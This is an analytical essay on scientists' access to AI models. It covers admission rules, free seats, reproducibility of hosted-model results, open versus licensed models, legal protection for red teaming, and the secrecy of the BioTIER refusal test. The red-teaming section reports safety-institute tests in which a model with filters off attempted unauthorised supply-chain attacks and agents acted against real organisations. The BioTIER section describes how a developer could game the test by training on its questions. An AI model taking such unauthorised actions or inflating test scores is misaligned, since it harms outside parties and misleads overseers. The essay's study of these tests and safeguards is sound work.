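All these rules treat access as a benefit, which is doubtful for a model that can explain how to grow an altered virus. That is why Toh and Jain's tiers narrow as systems become more capable. Giving such instructions to 1,000 more people would raise the risk for everyone, including the researchers equal access is supposed to help. An operator could also make access equal by refusing everyone, so equality is not a sufficient reason to open a dangerous capability.

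Critics of restriction reply that developers usually admit selected institutions, which can then publish first, win the next grant and hire the staff who will get them through the next access review. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* adds that if a few organisations control AI for science, their commercial or political priorities can shape what the whole world studies. Outsiders also lose the means to verify insiders' claims.

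The evidence on scientific credit is weaker than this reply suggests, at least for computing. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, the fifth with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90 per cent of the total GPU capability each year but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations. About 14.5 per cent of the papers in that fifth were among the most cited tenth, compared with 9.1 per cent of the rest. After adjusting for topic and other differences, a tenfold increase in hardware was associated with a rise of only about 3.5 percentile points in citations. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 6,517 papers, also found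 a correlation between computing and citations.

But these studies compare only researchers who published, so they leave out those who couldn't run their experiments. A shortage of GPUs is also easier to work around than a lack of permission, since a clever method may need less computing, whereas a virologist shouldn't be able to get past a model's filter by being clever. Nobody seems to have measured how much credit scientists gain from access to a restricted model.

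The concern about concentration supports better admission rules more than open access. A developer should restrict only dangerous requests and admit any group that meets the safety standard, whatever its size or country. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind doesn't do this. An American laboratory and a Dutch one with the same protocols pose roughly the same risk, yet only the American one can apply without a contract. OpenAI may find American universities easier to verify, but that would justify taking longer to check foreign universities, not excluding them from the plan.

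### Free seats, shared reviewers and sponsors

Free seats temporarily remove the price barrier. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced 10,000 free or discounted seats, with up to 25 per research group. If every group took all 25, the seats would cover only 400 groups. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, which allow five times as much use, cost $15 a month.

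The discount lasts a year. According to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, a premium seat regularly costs $100 a month and renews at whatever price applies at the time. A group with ten premium seats pays $1,800 in the first year and could pay $12,000 in the second. Groups would be wise to budget for that increase before building a long project around the seats. Anthropic also offers credits of up to $50,000 per project, which suit a single large job better than a subscription does.

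Free seats help less with the other barriers. When Anthropic announced them, biologists and chemists could use only its Opus models for their professional work. A free seat is also useless while a university is deciding whether to allow it. Lavinda recommends that programmes report how many awards people use, how long they take to start, whether institutions have approved the work, and whether the work is still going after a fixed period such as 90 days. They should also state who is accountable for added users. This information would be easy to collect and far more informative than the number of seats awarded.

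Small institutions could share staff they can't afford separately. If 20 colleges each spend 60 hours on an application, the total is 1,200 hours. A joint office might need 60 hours to prepare the common parts and 5 more for each college, or 160 hours in total. It could employ one biosafety specialist and one lawyer who learn the developers' requirements well. Public money may be available for such an office in the United States, where the NSF awarded $35 million in September 2026 for a centre to run its national AI research resource. The centre is still defining how the resource will work.

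A joint office works only if developers accept its checks. OpenAI approves organisations separately, and approval for one laboratory doesn't automatically cover another at the same university. Each college would still need someone on site who can notice misuse and report it within a day. But the office could train that person, which is much easier than hiring a security department.

Sponsorship lets an outsider use an established institution's access. A Canadian investigator can list foreign colleagues as collaborators on a computing request, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide*. OpenAI now lets holders of its free academic seats invite collaborators from other institutions, which it didn't allow in July. OpenAI still forbids organisations approved for GPT-Rosalind from sharing access with outside users.

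A sponsored researcher depends on the sponsor's goodwill. Allen and Taufer observe that researchers in American states with less federal research funding may find it easier to join large projects than to lead them, and sponsorship could have the same effect on outside researchers. An institute that sponsors outsiders should give them their own accounts, let them keep their results, and forbid sponsors from demanding authorship in exchange for access.

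Under Feldman and colleagues' scheme, a sponsoring institution also risks losing its own access because of the people it vouches for, so it will prefer those it already knows. Sponsorship is therefore likely to help a well-connected scientist at a poor university more than an equally good one without connections. A joint review office would help the second scientist more, because it could judge her laboratory without needing to know her.

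## What openness in research requires

A sponsored scientist with an account can run her experiment, but others may be unable to check it. A referee may have no access to the model, the company may have replaced it before the paper appears, and the university may never have said what its filter blocks. Solving each problem takes a different kind of openness.

### Open models, open research and open rules

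A model is open to the extent that its developer publishes the weights, training data and code. Research is open when scientists publish their methods and results in enough detail for others to repeat the work. Rules are open when a service's operator publishes who may use it and which requests it blocks, tells users when a guardrail has blocked a request, and gives reasons.

A service can have one kind of openness without the others. A historian who summarises letters with a closed commercial model can still make her research open by publishing every prompt, answer and correction. A university might run an open-weight model behind a filter whose settings only the computing centre knows.

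Models can also be open to different degrees. The European collaboration OpenEuroLLM released its model Prelude 9B with the weights, training code, logs and much of the training data, according to WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026). The American research institute Ai2 went further in one respect by releasing checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. It published 1,707 of them along with five small models, according to WATTBA's *Ai2 opent de training van vijf kleine taalmodellen voor onderzoek* (2026). Researchers can use the checkpoints to find out, for example, when a model learned to add, which they can't determine from the finished weights. The models are small enough for groups without much hardware to study.

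Publishing the rules is the easiest kind of openness to provide. How much published rules help attackers depends on how detailed they are. A notice that the service refuses protocols for growing certain pathogens reveals little that an attacker wouldn't learn from a first refusal, but a list of phrases that recently got past the filter would help a great deal.

### Why results from hosted models are hard to repeat

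A result is reproducible if someone else can follow the published method and get much the same answer. With a hosted model, the company controls part of the experiment and can change it. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most did not explain clearly enough which version of a model was running, or which filters and other components surrounded it.

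Suppose the sociologist with 2,000 interview transcripts asks a hosted model to mark those that mention money worries. In May she processes 1,000 interviews from 2025, and the model marks 30 per cent. In July she processes 1,000 from 2026, and it marks 36 per cent. Before reporting that money worries have grown, she learns that the company replaced the model in June. She can check whether the replacement affected her results by running 200 of the 2025 transcripts through the new model. If the old model marked 60 of them and the new one marks 72, the change of model explains the whole increase.

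She can do this only because she still has the old answers. If the company had withdrawn the model halfway through the first batch, she would have had to start again, a problem that Ahmed and colleagues also describe.

A filter can distort a result even if the model stays the same. Suppose a test has 60 easy biology questions, of which a model answers 90 per cent correctly, and 40 hard ones, of which it answers half correctly. Its score is 74 per cent. The company then tightens its filter, blocking 30 of the hard questions, and the researcher leaves those out. The model now gets 59 of the remaining 70 right, or 84 per cent. It appears to have improved by ten points, although its weights have not changed. Researchers should therefore report blocked requests separately instead of dropping them.

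Companies sometimes change filters without users noticing. SecureBio detected this summer's jump in Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals by running BioTIER again. A researcher who had used the model only once would have had no reason to suspect a change.

When two groups get different results from a hosted model, they can't inspect it to find out why. With downloaded weights, they could check that their files are identical and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each token, but many APIs let them compare only the answers.

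### What versions, archives and logs can repair

| Measure | What it repairs | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version with its own name | Unannounced replacement of the model | Changes to filters, and the model's eventual withdrawal |
| Archived weights | Withdrawal of the model | The cost of running it again |
| Change log | Doubt about what changed and when | Loss of the old behaviour |
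| Saved prompts and answers | Checking of the analysis | Repetition of the experiment |

A fixed version is the most useful of these during a project, because the researcher knows that the same weights process every request. But the version name usually refers only to the weights. The company may still change the filter in front of them, so an experiment on a sensitive subject can give different results under the same name.

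Archived weights last longer. Storing a large model is cheap, but running it again takes several expensive machines. The archive also needs the software, settings and system prompt used at the time. Even then, answers may differ slightly, because GPUs can round numbers differently depending on how many requests they are handling. A careful researcher runs each prompt several times and reports how much the answers vary.

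Only the company can archive a closed model. It could deposit the weights of withdrawn models at a trusted computing centre, which would run them for people checking published results without ever releasing the weights to the public. Storing the weights in another place would give thieves another chance to steal them, so the company might agree to this only for models well behind its best.

Researchers can use a change log, such as the one TU Delft keeps for TULIP, to see which results to recheck, although it can't bring back an old model. A useful log would cover guardrails as well as models. An operator that doesn't want to reveal its filter's threshold could number its settings and record, for example, that setting 14 replaced setting 13 on 12 June and affects biology. Researchers could then cite the number in their papers, and the operator could show a referee the details in confidence.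 Two weeks' notice of planned changes would let people finish experiments. Urgent repairs can't wait that long, so the operator would have to announce them afterwards.

Saved answers are the easiest to provide, and every researcher can keep them without help. Other people can then check how the researcher counted and interpreted the answers. If the answers quote interviews or patients, she may be unable to publish them, and the usual solution is a data archive with controlled access.

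### Apertus and GPT-NL

The Swiss AI Initiative, a public project, developed Apertus with a commitment to open weights, data and science. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), presents the models as a remedy for two common weaknesses: poor compliance with rules on training data and poor coverage of less common languages. It reports that they were the strongest open models of their size on multilingual tests.

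The Dutch research organisation TNO is building GPT-NL with SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute, using €13.5 million of public money. According to TNO's *GPT-NL*, the developers publish the source code and detailed information about the training data, but release the weights only under a controlled licence. Ahmed and colleagues expect Dutch academics to have access to the model, but not through an open download site such as Hugging Face.

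| | Apertus | GPT-NL |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open | Controlled licence |
| Training data | Open | Described in detail |
| Who can repeat an experiment | Anyone with the hardware | People whom the licence admits |
| If a data owner withdraws a text | Old copies stay in circulation | TNO can tell the users it has licensed |

TNO says it requires the licence so that it knows who uses the model and can tell them about changes, for instance when someone withdraws their data. TNO also gives data providers a say in the model's future and part of the revenue. A newspaper may be more willing to contribute its archive on these terms than to have it published in an open dataset. Apertus does not have to negotiate such terms, but it can use only data that it is allowed to share openly.

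Apertus is clearly better for science than GPT-NL. A researcher who wants to know whether a model derived an answer or reproduced it from a web page can search Apertus's training data, but for GPT-NL she has to rely on TNO's description or ask TNO to look. A colleague abroad who wants to repeat her experiment on GPT-NL must first find out whether the licence allows him to use it.

Neither project can avoid a conflict between respecting withdrawals of data and keeping experiments reproducible. If a newspaper withdraws its articles and TNO retrains the model, TNO may also have to retire the old weights to respect the newspaper's wishes. Nobody could then repeat experiments done with those weights, but if they stayed available, the withdrawal would have little effect. TNO could reasonably keep one copy of the old version and use it only to check published results, provided it told data owners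 about this before they contributed.

### Does science need open models?

The case for open models has four steps:

1. Science depends on people being able to check, repeat and extend one another's work.
2. When a language model contributes to a result, they need access to that model to do so.
3. Hosted access to a closed model isn't deep or lasting enough.
4. Science therefore needs models that researchers can download and inspect.

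The directors of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) and a colleague point out in HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) that AI grew out of shared methods, datasets and code. University researchers could build on the image collection ImageNet, for example, because its makers had published it. The essay contrasts this with Google DeepMind, which has introduced six-month embargoes on some research and no longer publishes technical details of its leading models.

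The second step is true only of some research. If a closed model writes a mathematical proof or a program that analyses earthquake data, others can check the result without the model. If the model is used as a measuring instrument, as it is by the sociologist, others need the same model or good evidence that a substitute gives similar readings. If the model is itself the subject of the research, there may be no substitute.

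The third step describes most current services fairly well, but companies could change them. An API with fixed versions, remote inspection and an archive would meet many researchers' needs. They would still depend on the company to continue the service, and a university can't build a ten-year research programme on a service that may end next year. That gives science a strong reason to have some capable open models that no company can withdraw, though it doesn't follow that every model must be open.

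Attackers can download an open model too, and the Stanford essay doesn't discuss this objection from misuse. Its examples are mostly methods, datasets and software libraries, and nobody could have used them to get laboratory advice on a pathogen. The objection is serious for a model with a large marginal risk, but it gives no reason to hide a university's refusal policy or a historian's prompts.

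One compromise is to open weaker models and restrict stronger ones, which would serve a lot of research well. For example, someone studying how models learn grammar can probably learn more from Ai2's checkpoints than from a few answers by the strongest closed model. But findings from small models may not hold for large ones, and some behaviour appears only in the strongest. A researcher could develop a method on an open model, then ask for deeper access to a closed one to test whether it still works. This narrower request would be easier for a company to grant.

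The compromise also needs a rule for deciding when a model counts as weak. Age alone is a poor rule, because a model that can help someone grow a dangerous virus in 2026 can still do so in 2028. Release becomes safer only if comparable help is already public or defences have improved, so somebody has to test whether either is true before each release.

Developers could also make a model safer to release openly by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Marshall and colleagues propose this for the topics in BioTIER's catastrophe-avoidance class, which cover only a very small part of biology. An attacker who downloaded such a model couldn't recover the missing knowledge by removing its refusals alone. They might add some of it by fine-tuning, but would first have to find the material. This seems a better basis for open release than refusals alone, although a model might still infer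 some of what was left out.

### Research on what models refuse to do

Safety researchers often have to ask a model for things it should refuse. For example, a tester has to ask for help with a cyberattack to learn whether the model would give it. Deliberately trying to make a model misbehave is called red teaming, and it can look just like an attack to the developer.

Testers also need some guardrails switched off. Britain's AI Security Institute turned off the cybersecurity filters when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that this showed what the model would attempt without those filters blocking it. The model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models had.

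Such tests can themselves cause harm. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026 with open internet access and some filters off. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In the GPT-6 Astra tests, another model simulated the whole environment, so no action could reach the outside world. A university that allows such research should insist on similar isolation.

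Researchers without such arrangements risk losing their accounts. Harrington and Vermeulen cite evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended the accounts of people doing research in the public interest. In one case, researchers testing whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material lost several paid accounts without a refund. At a university with a shared gateway account, a red-teaming project needs its own key so that a ban is less likely to affect the gateway's other users. The university should also tell the model provider about the project in advance.

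Researchers also face legal risks. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer system without authorisation, and lets companies sue over it. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to information don't break this law merely by using their access for an improper purpose. Someone who sends forbidden prompts through her own account has therefore arguably broken only the company's terms. But courts haven't settled how the law applies to red teaming, and Harrington and Vermeulen argue that this uncertainty discourages research.

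A safe harbour would remove part of this risk. It is a promise by the developer not to ban or sue researchers who test a model in good faith under stated rules. The rules might require them to register the project beforehand, attack no real targets, store dangerous answers securely and give the developer time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Without registration, an attacker could claim to be a researcher after getting caught.

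In August 2024, only two of the six developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had an explicit safe harbour for security research, such as finding a way to steal data. It was unclear whether any of the six protected safety research, such as getting a model to produce dangerous instructions. Companies may have broadened their promises since then. A researcher should check that the wording covers her planned work.

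Even a well-written safe harbour has limits. It doesn't switch off a filter or give anyone deeper access. It binds only the company that makes it, so a prosecutor or a copyright owner could still take legal action. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research, but a policy is easier to withdraw than a law.

The developer also has a conflict of interest if it decides who counts as acting in good faith. Harrington and Vermeulen found that companies controlled admission to their own research programmes and could favour work that suited them. Anthropic, for instance, donated model credits to a public American programme but not for research on model safety. Independent reviewers could assess applications instead. The EU already has a similar system for large online platforms, in which a national regulator decides which researchers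 may request internal data.

Independent review would help most with research that might embarrass the company. The reviewers would need technical expertise and a way to protect trade secrets. They would also need legal authority, because a company could otherwise ignore any recommendation it disliked. Review would also add delay. For ordinary red teaming through an API, a clear safe harbour is probably enough. Review is worth the trouble when a researcher needs filters switched off or wants to inspect a model's internals.

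### When outside testers lose access

Even well-connected evaluators need companies' permission to test models. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading companies voluntarily let it test models before release. Kelly (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests for the first time.

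About two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. The official explanation, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

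Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, names Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. The institute could presumably still buy access to these models, but it would be testing them after their public release and with the filters on. It couldn't buy access to Mythos 5.1, because that model was available only to selected American organisations.

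On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The administration and the two companies did not immediately answer questions from Reuters. By December, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) had reported results for a newer OpenAI model, again with safeguards off. This shows that the institute had deep access to OpenAI's models, though not necessarily before release.

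The American government had a plausible reason to go first if a model could find weaknesses in its systems. But it set no public limit on how long the British should wait. A fixed head start of, for example, two weeks would have met the security concern and let the institute plan. The reversal also permits companies to share models but doesn't require them to, so the institute could lose access again if a company or the White House changed its mind. A university laboratory has much less influence than a government institute and should expect less secure access.

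### A safety test that outsiders can't check

BioTIER, the test of refusals in biology, is only partly open. Marshall and colleagues published their method, their classification of topics and a tracker of models' scores. SecureBio gives the full set of questions only to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers who ask for it.

There are good reasons to restrict the 398 questions. They amount to a list of things that a person planning an attack might want to know. If they were public, they would also end up in training data, and a model could then raise its score by learning to refuse those particular questions without becoming safer on others, which would make the test useless.

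The restriction prevents outsiders from judging whether the specialists sorted the questions sensibly. Some virologists, for example, would disagree with restricting the question about a virus that grows poorly in culture. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer uses BioTIER to test its own model, cautions that a high refusal rate doesn't show how much is lost when a model refuses legitimate requests. The warning is helpful, but most readers of the report can't see the questions to estimate that loss.

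The arrangement also gives the questions to the companies with the most to gain from a high score. A developer could train its model on them, perhaps without meaning to. SecureBio could guard against this by keeping some questions private and testing models on them itself. If a model refuses 95 per cent of the shared questions but only 70 per cent of comparable hidden ones, its developer has probably trained it on the shared ones.

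Outside specialists could check the sorting without publishing anything dangerous. Suppose three of them classify a random sample of 60 questions without seeing BioTIER's answers, and disagree with it on 6. That would suggest a disagreement rate of about 10 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 20 per cent. SecureBio could publish this estimate beside the scores.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for the 144 harmless questions. By BioTIER's standard, every model should answer them for everyone, so publishing half would create almost no risk of misuse. Some models might learn to answer the published half, but comparing their scores on the two halves would show whether they had. Publishing half would also let biologists see what the test counts as harmless, and whether those questions resemble the ones that guardrails block in their own work.
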